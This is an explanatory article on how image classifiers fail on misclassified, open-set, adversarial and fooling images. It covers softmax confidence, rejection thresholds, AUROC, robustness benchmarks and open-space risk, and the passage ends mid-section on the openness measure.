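# Misclassified, open-set, adversarial and fooling images: four ways an image classifier fails

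## What kinds of image make a classifier fail?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. The label comes from a list that the developers fix before training. The list researchers use most comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and has 1,000 entries, including hammerhead shark, great white shark, scuba diver and baseball. The entries on the list are the classifier's known classes.

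Developers train the classifier, today nearly always a neural network, on labeled photographs. They then measure its accuracy, the share of new photographs for which its top answer matches the label. Classifiers do well by this measure. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 31,250 ImageNet test photographs, and the best, EVA-02, reached 90% accuracy.

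A test of this kind leaves out many of the images a user may submit. One might be a photograph of a fish that is not on the list, or a shark photograph whose pixels somebody has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the answer wrong. Somebody can also build a pattern that a person would find meaningless but that still gets the label "hammerhead shark". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) shows these three cases in one figure, beside a shark photograph that the network labelled correctly. Every classifier also sometimes mislabels an ordinary photograph, which makes four kinds of failure. They differ in how they arise and in what the classifier should have returned.

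### From pixels to a label

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that record how much red, green and blue each pixel contains. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sums and passes on the results. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the labels. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each known class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 of them for every picture.

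A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. Bendale and Boult write it as follows, where $v_j(x)$ is the logit of class $j$ for image $x$, and $N$ is the number of known classes:

$$P(y=j \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{v_i(x)}}$$

A toy classifier with three known classes, hammerhead, great white shark and scuba diver, might produce the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.844 for hammerhead, 0.114 for great white and 0.042 for scuba diver, so the classifier returns "hammerhead".

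Because the exponential grows fast, a modest change in one logit can change the softmax values substantially. For example, if the hammerhead logit rises from 4 to 5, its softmax value rises from 0.844 to 0.936. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 4 from each of the original three logits leaves 0, −2 and −3, and the softmax values stay the same. A picture with weak scores for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as one with strong scores.

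The sum in the denominator includes only the known classes, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. With three classes, the largest probability cannot be below one third. With 1,000, it can be as low as 0.001, but one class still has the highest probability (barring an exact tie), and the classifier returns its label. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption, which is that the data contain a fixed set of classes and no others exist. Under this assumption, a classifier trained on cats and dogs treats every image as a cat or a dog.

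Bendale and Boult accept that adding a class called "other" and filling it with examples can work for things the developers foresee, but they object that nobody can collect examples of every unknown object.

Newer vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text, need no fixed list of names in training. The user supplies a set of names, and the model returns the one whose text fits the image best. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out that this set is still a closed list. They ran six of these models on ImageNet after removing the correct name for each picture, so that every answer had to be wrong, and the models often returned one of the remaining names with high confidence.

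Chat models that accept images can give an answer that isn't on the list of classes, because they answer in free text. Kisel and colleagues gave several of them the 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to choose one. GPT-4o (2024) answered off the list for 5.3% of the photographs. Annotators who re-checked the labels found that 4.3% of the test set showed no listed class, and on those photographs GPT-4o answered off the list 16.4% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did so for 42.5% of those photographs, but also for 26.8% of all photographs, so an off-list answer from it is a poor sign that no listed class is present.

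### Confidence and rejection

The classifier's confidence is its largest softmax value, 0.844 in the toy example, but this doesn't mean it has an 84% chance of being right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then fed it random noise. Its average confidence was 91%. They attributed much of this to the exponential in softmax, for the reason the toy example illustrates.

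Yet they also found that confidence tends to be lower on errors and on foreign inputs than on correct answers. That makes it usable for rejection, which means declining to give any known label. The simplest rule, which Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970, needs only a threshold $t$:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } \max_j P(y=j \mid x) < t \\ \text{the top class} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

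With $t = 0.9$, the toy classifier rejects the photograph at 0.844 and would accept it at 0.936. A higher threshold should lower the error rate among the remaining answers but also reject more pictures, including some that the classifier had right. The best threshold depends on how serious an error would be.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an image. It may be ambiguous, meaning that it lies close to the border between two classes, or novel, meaning that it falls where there was little or no training data. A confidence threshold works fairly well for ambiguity, because if two classes have equal logits, neither can have a softmax value above one half, so confidence has to drop. Confidence need not drop for a novel image. If the image produces one logit well above the rest, the classifier accepts it. Bendale and Boult similarly object that such a threshold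 rejects uncertain predictions, which is different from rejecting unknown classes.

### Four failures around one shark

In the paper's figure, AlexNet, an early and widely used ImageNet classifier, correctly labeled a real photograph of a hammerhead with a confidence of 0.57. It also assigned the label "hammerhead" to a photograph of a fish from a class outside its list, with a confidence of 0.25, and to a synthetic pattern, with a confidence of 0.98. It labeled a hammerhead photograph with nearly invisible changes to its pixels "scuba diver", with a confidence of 0.32.

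An unaltered photograph of a hammerhead that the network labels "great white shark" would be a misclassified image, though the figure doesn't include a shark example of this kind. Bendale and Boult note that hammerhead photographs also produce high scores for the great white, because sharks share so many visual features. They give AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs as about 57%, so it misclassified many ordinary photographs.

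The hammerhead labelled as a great white is an ordinary misclassification, meaning that an image of a known class got the wrong label and nobody had altered it to cause the error. The unlisted fish is an open-set image, a recognisable image whose true class is not among the known classes. The shark labelled as a scuba diver is an adversarial image, made by starting with an image of a known class and searching against a model for a slight alteration that makes the answer wrong. The synthetic pattern is a fooling image. It also comes from a search against a model, but people cannot recognise it, and the model labels it with high confidence.

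A confidence threshold of 0.5 would reject the fish and the altered shark in the figure but keep the real shark and the pattern. Moving the threshold does not help, because any value high enough to reject the pattern (0.98) also rejects the real shark (0.57). The pictures are hand-picked, so they show that confidence can rank images in the wrong order, but not how often this happens.

That is why researchers usually score a detector on how it orders inputs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of one group that the detector flags correctly against the share of the other group that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. When the task is to flag bad inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret AUROC as the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad input above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing yields 0.5, and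 a perfect detector yields 1.

The shark figure gives a small example of how to calculate AUROC. The classifier's confidence is 0.57 on the one good input, the real shark, and 0.25, 0.32 and 0.98 on the three bad ones. A detector that treats low confidence as a sign of trouble ranks the fish and the altered shark correctly against the real shark, but not the pattern, which has the highest confidence of all. Two of the three pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.67.

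Confidence scores can rank images well even when the values themselves are absurd. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 on the random noise that received an average confidence of 91%, because real digits mostly scored even higher. The threshold for separating the two would have to be very high.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common bad inputs are. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, a vision-language model called CLIP gave 31,023 correct answers with the full list of names and 50,000 forced errors with the correct names removed. Using confidence to tell them apart gave an AUROC of 0.80, but at the threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% of the answers that passed were correct. With fewer unknown objects, that percentage would have been much higher for the same detector, and its AUROC would have stayed the same.

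### How the images in use can differ from those in training

Unlike an ordinary shark photograph, the fish and the noise do not come from the source that supplied the training pictures. Any difference between the images a model is given in use and those it was trained on is called distribution shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides it into two kinds, using a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. Under covariate shift, the images change, so $P(X)$ changes, but the classes stay the same. Under semantic shift, the classes themselves change, typically because new ones appear. New classes bring new images, so both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$ change.

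Valdenegro-Toro illustrates covariate shift with a network that learns from photographs of dogs and then receives drawings of dogs. A pencil sketch of a hammerhead would likewise be covariate shift, whereas a photograph of the unlisted fish is semantic shift. The aim is still to classify the sketch correctly, because hammerhead is on the classifier's list. Since the fish's class is not, Yang and colleagues conclude that the model should make no prediction for it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, which in practice usually means from an unknown class.

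Papers differ on how to separate semantic shift from covariate shift. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in the labels that go with given images while $P(X)$ stays fixed. This fits a word whose meaning changes over time but not a new animal, whose photographs are new images too, so the account by Yang and colleagues seems better. Wang and colleagues' experiments still follow the usual practice. They test semantic shift with classes from a larger version of ImageNet that are not among the standard 1,000, and covariate shift with corrupted and restyled pictures of the standard classes. Valdenegro-Toro allows new classes to count as covariate shift. It is safest to use "covariate shift" for changes in how images look and "semantic shift" for changes in what they show.

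The distinction between semantic and covariate shift is not enough to separate the four failures. Open-set images are semantic shift by definition. An ordinary misclassification needs no shift, since a network can get a photograph wrong even when it comes from the same source as the training set. Yang and colleagues list adversarial images under covariate shift, alongside changes of style, although a pencil sketch and an image produced by a search against a model cause errors for very different reasons. Fooling images fit awkwardly under either heading, because a pattern that depicts nothing has no class, familiar or new.

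### Three questions that separate the four

Three yes-or-no questions distinguish the four kinds of image. Was the classifier trained on the image's true class? Would a person recognise anything in the image? Did somebody find the image by searching for one that makes the model fail?

| Kind of failure | Shark example | True class known? | Recognisable to a person? | Found by a search against the model? | Right response |
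|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misclassification | Untouched hammerhead, labelled "great white shark" | Yes | Yes | No | The correct label |
| Open-set image | Unlisted fish, labelled "hammerhead" | No | Yes | No | Rejection |
| Adversarial image | Altered hammerhead, labelled "scuba diver" | Yes | Yes | Yes | The correct label |
| Fooling image | Synthetic pattern, labelled "hammerhead" | No | No | Yes | Rejection |

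The right response depends only on whether the image's true class is one of the known classes. A picture of a hammerhead with a few thousand slightly altered pixels still shows a hammerhead, so "hammerhead" is the correct label. Rejecting the image would be better than labelling it "scuba diver", and might be good enough in a car or a hospital, but the classifier would still have failed on an object it was built to label. The same applies to the unaltered shark image. For the fish and the pattern, no label on the list is right, so rejection is the only correct response.

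Whether an image came from a search doesn't change the right response, but it strongly affects how often the failure will occur. Unaltered pictures of sharks and pictures of unlisted fish turn up in ordinary use, and a developer can estimate how often by collecting pictures. Adversarial and fooling images turn up when somebody makes them. None of the table's three answers is available to the classifier when a picture arrives. A person fills in the table afterwards, and a detector has to guess the first column from the numbers inside the network.

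Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers, but two are impossible because an image in which nobody can recognise anything has no true class that could be on the list. Only four of the remaining six have names. One unnamed kind is a recognisable object whose class is not on the list, in an image that somebody has used a search to alter. The other is a meaningless image that nobody searched for, such as the random noise that Hendrycks and Gimpel fed to their digit classifier.

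### Where the names come from

The names come from separate lines of research that began within about two years of each other. In July 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, the task of labelling known classes correctly while rejecting unknown ones, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They were concerned that a classifier which separates dogs from frogs and birds by a flat boundary will label everything on the dog side "dog", including a raccoon, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used it for images they had altered almost imperceptibly, using a search that maximised the network's error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits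 them with first observing the effect. A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced unrecognisable pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and mutates the images that score best. They called the results "fooling images", and networks labelled some of them with 99.99% confidence. The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" came later, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes it to Hendrycks and Gimpel.

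Bendale and Boult discussed these kinds of image together in their 2016 paper presenting OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that adds an entry for "unknown". Their test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs of known classes, 15,000 photographs from about 360 categories dropped from an earlier ImageNet list, and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. Adversarial images appear in the shark figure and the discussion but not in the test, because Bendale and Boult reasoned that the score would have depended mostly on which ones they chose to make. A hammerhead image altered to be classified as a baseball should be easy to reject, but one altered to be classified as a great white should not, and they knew of no natural mix of the two to sample from.

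## Why are ordinary images of known classes misclassified?

The best classifier in Kisel and colleagues' comparison misclassified one in ten unaltered ImageNet photographs. Some of these errors come from classes that look alike, some from problems with the dataset's labels, and some from other things in the photograph. Classifiers make more errors when images differ from the training images because of blur, an unusual camera angle or a change of style.

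### Errors on standard photographs

Similar classes are an obvious cause of misclassification. ImageNet includes both hammerheads and great white sharks, and both Norwich and Norfolk terriers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) regard confusing the two terriers as much less of a fault than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.

A photograph can also show objects from several known classes. Bendale and Boult's paper has an example that shows both an agama (a kind of lizard) and a jeep. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a classifier that names the other object is counted as wrong even though that object is in the photograph.

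Sometimes the label is at fault. Kisel and colleagues' annotators found no listed class in 4.3% of the test photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image network that learns from photographs without labels, and its results give a rough idea of how much labels matter. A classifier built on this network scored 88.4% on the ImageNet validation set with the original labels and 90.4% with revised labels called ReaL, so the revision removed about a sixth of its apparent errors.

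Backgrounds mislead classifiers too. Training links a whole picture to a label, so a network can learn to associate the label with things that often surround the object. Hendrycks and colleagues examined tens of thousands of photographs that a network had misclassified and found that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Colour and texture also had too much influence. Different pictures of the same swimming alligator were labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

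### Four tests with harder pictures

Researchers have built separate test sets for different kinds of change, including ImageNet-C for damage to the picture. According to *RobustART* (2021), ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions follow fixed procedures, with no search for changes that fool a model, so a mistake on a blurred hammerhead is still an ordinary misclassification.

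ImageNet-R tests how classifiers handle changes in style. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes it as 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroidery. ObjectNet tests how they handle changes in pose, viewpoint and background, using about 50,000 crowd-sourced photographs of objects in unusual arrangements. It has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes that ObjectNet's makers controlled the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

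ImageNet-A collects natural photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified. The "A" stands for "adversarial", though that word usually refers to altered images and these are unaltered. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes different enough that confusing them is hard to excuse, then downloaded photographs of them from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and picked clear pictures of a single class by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions and 80 after the selection by hand. The full set has 7,500 photographs.

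"Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates that people correctly classify about 90% of the images in its ImageNet-A dataset. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% correctly, and DenseNet-121, a different design that was not used to select the images, about 2%. On standard photographs of the same 200 classes, ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more. The networks therefore shared weaknesses, which were hard to fix with the methods of the time. Changing the training images added about five percentage points at best, and training on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly help with the other 20%. Better network designs helped more, raising the highest score in these experiments to 28.2%.

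Since then the gap has almost closed. The table gives results from *DINOv3* for its own network and for PE-Core, which learned from pictures paired with text. The researchers froze each network and trained only a final layer on ImageNet.

| Test set | What changes | DINOv3 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Nothing | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| ObjectNet | Pose, viewpoint, background | 79.0% | 80.2% |
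| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital effects | 19.6 | 22.7 |

The figures are accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, where they are error scores (lower is better). *IronViT* (2026) reports newer results for models that choose among class names without training on ImageNet's labels. A smaller PE-Core model scored 90.2% on ImageNet-A, equal to the estimate for people, and 95.3% on ImageNet-R, but only 83.6% on ImageNet itself.

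ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover 200 classes, and at least in ImageNet-A these exclude many of the closest pairs, so the scores are not directly comparable. They don't show that embroidered sharks are easier to recognise than photographed ones. ImageNet-A also targets the mistakes of ResNet-50. A model with a high score avoids those mistakes, but a similar search against a current model might well find others. ObjectNet leaves more room for improvement, since both networks still misclassify about a fifth of its photographs.

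### Ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong

If some errors are unavoidable, it helps to know which answers to distrust. Failure prediction scores each answer so that right answers rank above wrong ones. The system can then abstain on the lowest-ranked pictures and pass them to a person. Unlike out-of-distribution detection, failure prediction assesses the answer rather than where the picture came from. A snowy photograph that the classifier labels correctly should be kept, no matter how different it looks from the training pictures.

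A risk-coverage curve shows how well this works. Coverage is the share of pictures that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, seven of them correctly, and we sort them by confidence:

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | Wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
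| 4 | 0.91 | Right | 40% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.86 | Right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.80 | Right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.71 | Wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.62 | Right | 80% | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.48 | Wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | Right | 100% | 3/10 = 0.30 |

Answering everything gives a risk of 0.30, and abstaining on the four least confident answers lowers it to 0.17. Reducing coverage further to 30% raises the risk to 0.33, because the confident mistake at rank 3 is now one of only three answers.

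The area under the curve summarises the risk across all thresholds. For ten pictures it is roughly the average of the ten risks, which is 0.212. The mistake at rank 3 accounts for about two thirds of this, since it counts at every coverage from 30% up. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, but the area would still be 0.065 because full coverage includes them. Subtracting this minimum leaves an excess of 0.147, which is due to the ranking alone. Without the subtraction, a more accurate classifier would get a better score even if its confidence were no more informative.

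In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel ranked answers by confidence, which became the standard baseline for this task. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The ranking got worse as the classifiers' error rates rose, from 1.7% to 5% to 21%. Average confidence on the wrong answers was 86%, 80% and 66% respectively, so here too wrong answers can have high confidence even where the ranking works.

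### What a single confidence number leaves out

Ten years later, plain confidence is still hard to beat. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for signs of error that confidence misses. They started with the network's second-to-last layer, which describes each photograph with a list of numbers called features. ViT-B/16, a common network, has 768 features. The last layer computes the logits from these features, and confidence reduces all 768 to a single number.

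Near any given photograph, small changes along one direction in this 768-dimensional space affect confidence. Small changes in the 767 directions at right angles to it have almost no effect, just as walking along a hill's contour line doesn't change your height. This argument holds only for small changes, and the direction differs from picture to picture. It also doesn't prove that the other 767 directions contain useful information about errors, so Shin and Kim had to test that experimentally.

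Their method, CANARY, needs no retraining of the network. It works in four steps:

1. Take the training photographs that the classifier labels correctly and find the 512 directions along which their features vary most. Remove these, because they mostly separate the classes, and confidence already reflects that. For ViT-B/16, 256 dimensions remain.
2. For a new photograph, compare what remains of its features with the same remainder for training photographs of the predicted class. Measure the distance $d$ to the 100th nearest.
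3. Convert the distance into a score $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation photographs that have a larger distance. Convert confidence into a similar score $s_m$, the share that have lower confidence.
4. Combine the two, with a weight $w$ tuned on ordinary validation photographs:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Suppose the classifier labels a hammerhead "great white shark" with $s_m = 0.6$, meaning that its confidence is higher than that of 60% of correct answers. The image's leftover features are unusual for a great white, with $s_r = 0.05$. With $w = 0.8$, the combined score is −1.01, while a correctly labelled photograph with $s_m = s_r = 0.5$ scores −0.69. CANARY therefore ranks the mistake below the correct answer, whereas confidence alone would have ranked it above.

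Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of changed pictures: the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Measured by excess area under the risk-coverage curve, CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of the 385 settings. Measured by AUROC, it did so in 379, and it never trailed plain confidence by more than 0.0002. It was the best of 20 methods in 308 settings.

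The gains are much less impressive than the count. On ViT-B/16, the average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545, so CANARY correctly ordered about eight more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On EfficientNet-B4, where plain confidence was weakest, the average rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406. The same network had the largest gain on ImageNet-R, from 0.813 to 0.841. Shin and Kim found that, in general, the worse a network's confidence ranks its answers on ordinary photographs, the more CANARY helps. The count of 385 also depends heavily on synthetic damage, since 375 of the settings come from ImageNet-C and the same validation photographs recur throughout.

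CANARY adds only about 50 microseconds per photograph on a desktop graphics card, so even a small gain may be worth having. But on ImageNet-A, it raised ResNet-50's score only from 0.554 to 0.556, which is still close to guessing. CANARY also has nothing to detect if a hammerhead's features look typical of a great white in every direction, a limit that Shin and Kim acknowledge.

### Why detectors for unknown classes do worse

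The comparison with CANARY included several detectors designed to flag images from unknown classes. On average, they were worse than plain confidence at catching ordinary errors. On ViT-B/16, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854, against 0.707 for a detector called ViM, 0.494 for Deep kNN and 0.423 for one based on Mahalanobis distance. The last two scores are worse than guessing. The gap depends on the network. On ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.807, compared with 0.853 for confidence.

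Detecting misclassified images is a different task from detecting foreign content. A detector that looks for foreign content is unlikely to flag a hammerhead that the classifier labels "great white shark", because the image fits in with the training pictures. The same detector may reject a correctly labelled hammerhead because the picture is noisy.

Shin and Kim add that much of what such detectors measure is how clearly an image falls into one class, which confidence already captures. In one experiment, they measured the distance from leftover features to either the predicted class or the whole training set. Using the predicted class improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when distance was combined with confidence.

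One exception to the rule is ImageNet-R, where fDBD, a detector for unknown classes, beat both plain confidence and CANARY on all five networks. With ViT-B/16, it scored 0.856, against 0.827 for confidence and 0.829 for CANARY. But its average over all the changed pictures was lower than confidence's, so it would be a good choice only for someone who knew in advance what kind of change to expect.

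### Models that state their confidence in words

Users of chat models usually can't see softmax values, but they can ask for a confidence estimate. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, did this with GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since superseded. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to pictures at five levels of severity, then asked the models questions about the pictures and requested a confidence between 0 and 100%.

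Accuracy fell as the damage to the images increased, but the models' stated confidence, mostly between 80 and 100%, fell more slowly or hardly at all. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly named the tag on its ear with 95% confidence. After moderate noise was added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On counting questions, the models had to give a range they were 95% sure contained the true number. Most of the time, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it.

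The test used only 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 on counting, because people had to check the answers by hand. So few questions make comparisons between the three models unreliable, but overconfidence appeared in all three experiments. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of the accuracy figures, which makes a model that refuses the hardest pictures look more accurate.

Newer models are far more accurate, but they still make visual mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, 316 of them with an image. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. At least three out of four people had to solve the original question in each family, and at least one model from a panel had to fail each question at least once. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of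 questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required a model to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual errors. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that were hard for models, so the questions don't represent everyday use. Many of the images are AI-generated, and the questions require more than a class label.

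Other tests support this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception. Misidentifying an object, a person or a role, the error closest to ordinary misclassification, accounted for 20% of all the failures. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 16% of 2,876 items in each of three runs, and counting was the worst category, at 62%.

Current models also don't reliably signal when they are wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models included doubt or alternatives, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Without the same figures for correct answers, it isn't clear whether doubt in any of these models' answers is a useful warning of error.

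More reasoning before answering improved accuracy on visual questions only slightly. When the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was raised from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic ones.

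## What happens when the image belongs to no known class?

A classifier should reject the unlisted fish in the shark figure. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a classifier to do this, partly for geometric reasons.

### Open space

A classifier learns the boundaries between known classes, but not where a class ends in directions where there is no other known class. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from any training data "open space" and the risk of assigning a known label there "open space risk".

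Suppose a linear classifier describes every photograph with two numbers. The hammerheads in its training set lie within a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 0), and the great whites within a circle of radius 1 around (−2, 0). The classifier separates them with the vertical line halfway between and labels everything to the right "hammerhead". A photograph of a teapot at (50, 80) gets that label too, although it is about 93 units from the center of the hammerhead circle.

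Scheirer and colleagues express the risk as a ratio:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the classifier assigns the label "hammerhead" and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains the open space and the training examples. The ratio is the share of the hammerhead region that lies in open space. In the example, let the open space be everything outside the two circles and let $S_o$ be a disc of radius 10 around the origin. The label "hammerhead" covers half the disc, an area of $50\pi$, of which the training circle takes up $\pi$. The risk is 49/50, or 0.98. With a disc of radius 100 it is 0.9998, and it approaches 1 as the disc grows. The last layer of a neural network is also a linear classifier, applied to the network's features, so it too divides the whole feature space among the known classes.

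Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second border parallel to the first. In the example, the classifier might answer "hammerhead" only in the strip between 1 and 3 on the horizontal axis. That lowers the risk to 0.92 for the disc of radius 10, but it is back to 0.99 for the disc of radius 100. The strip is still infinite, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out. Only a closed region solves this problem. A circle of radius 2 around the hammerheads has a risk of 0.75 however large the disc becomes, and OpenMax also keeps the risk bounded. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later definition with an explicit distance, in which open space is everything more than a radius $r$ from every training example.

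Low open space risk is easy to achieve by rejecting nearly everything. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the $f$ that minimises a sum:

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_\varepsilon(f)$$

The term $R_\varepsilon$ measures errors on the training data, and $\lambda_r$ sets their weight. A tight region around the training hammerheads would reject a hammerhead photographed from an odd angle, while a loose one would accept the unlisted fish.

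The ratio measures volume and ignores how often unknown objects appear in each part of the space. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the formula as only one possibility. The omission matters in practice because real unknown objects aren't spread evenly through open space, and many land close to a known class.

### Unknowns that developers can and cannot train on

Developers can collect pictures of things outside the list and train the classifier to put them in an extra class called "other". *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) borrows Donald Rumsfeld's terms and calls the contents of such a class known unknowns. Unknown unknowns are classes the developers had no information about during training. For a classifier of hammerheads, great whites and scuba divers, tuna photographs labelled "other" would be known unknowns, and a deep-sea fish nobody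 had thought of would be an unknown unknown.

Training on known unknowns only partly helps a classifier handle unknown unknowns. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the "other" class, then tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of the characters fell in the "other" region of the feature space, but many still overlapped with the digits, and the network gave some of these a high probability of being a particular digit. The researchers blame the design of the "other" class, which forces all unknown things into one region even if they have nothing in common.

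*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with photographs. A network was trained to recognize keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like anything in the "other" class. This supports Bendale and Boult's objection that an "other" class works only for things the developers foresee.

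### Why close relatives are harder to reject

*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, calls a set of unknown images "near" if only the classes differ from the known ones and "far" if the style obviously differs too. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near because they are similar pictures of other classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) observes that most datasets in the research literature were far, which means that many published scores describe the easier task of detecting far images.

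In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) measured how the similarity between unknown and known classes affects detection. ImageNet arranges its categories in a tree, with elephants, for example, under mammals. They used distances in this tree to pick 1,000 "easy" unknown classes, far from the standard 1,000, and 1,000 "hard" ones close to them. They also divided bird species into known and unknown, and graded the unknown ones by how many of 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill, they shared with a known species. AUROC fell from 0.79 on the easy set to 0.73 on the hard set for ImageNet, and from 0.88 to 0.79 for birds.

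The number of unknown classes made much less difference. Scheirer and colleagues had proposed a measure called openness, which depends only on how many classes there are. When the classifier has to recognise every class it was trained on, openness is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}} + N_{\text{test}}}}$$

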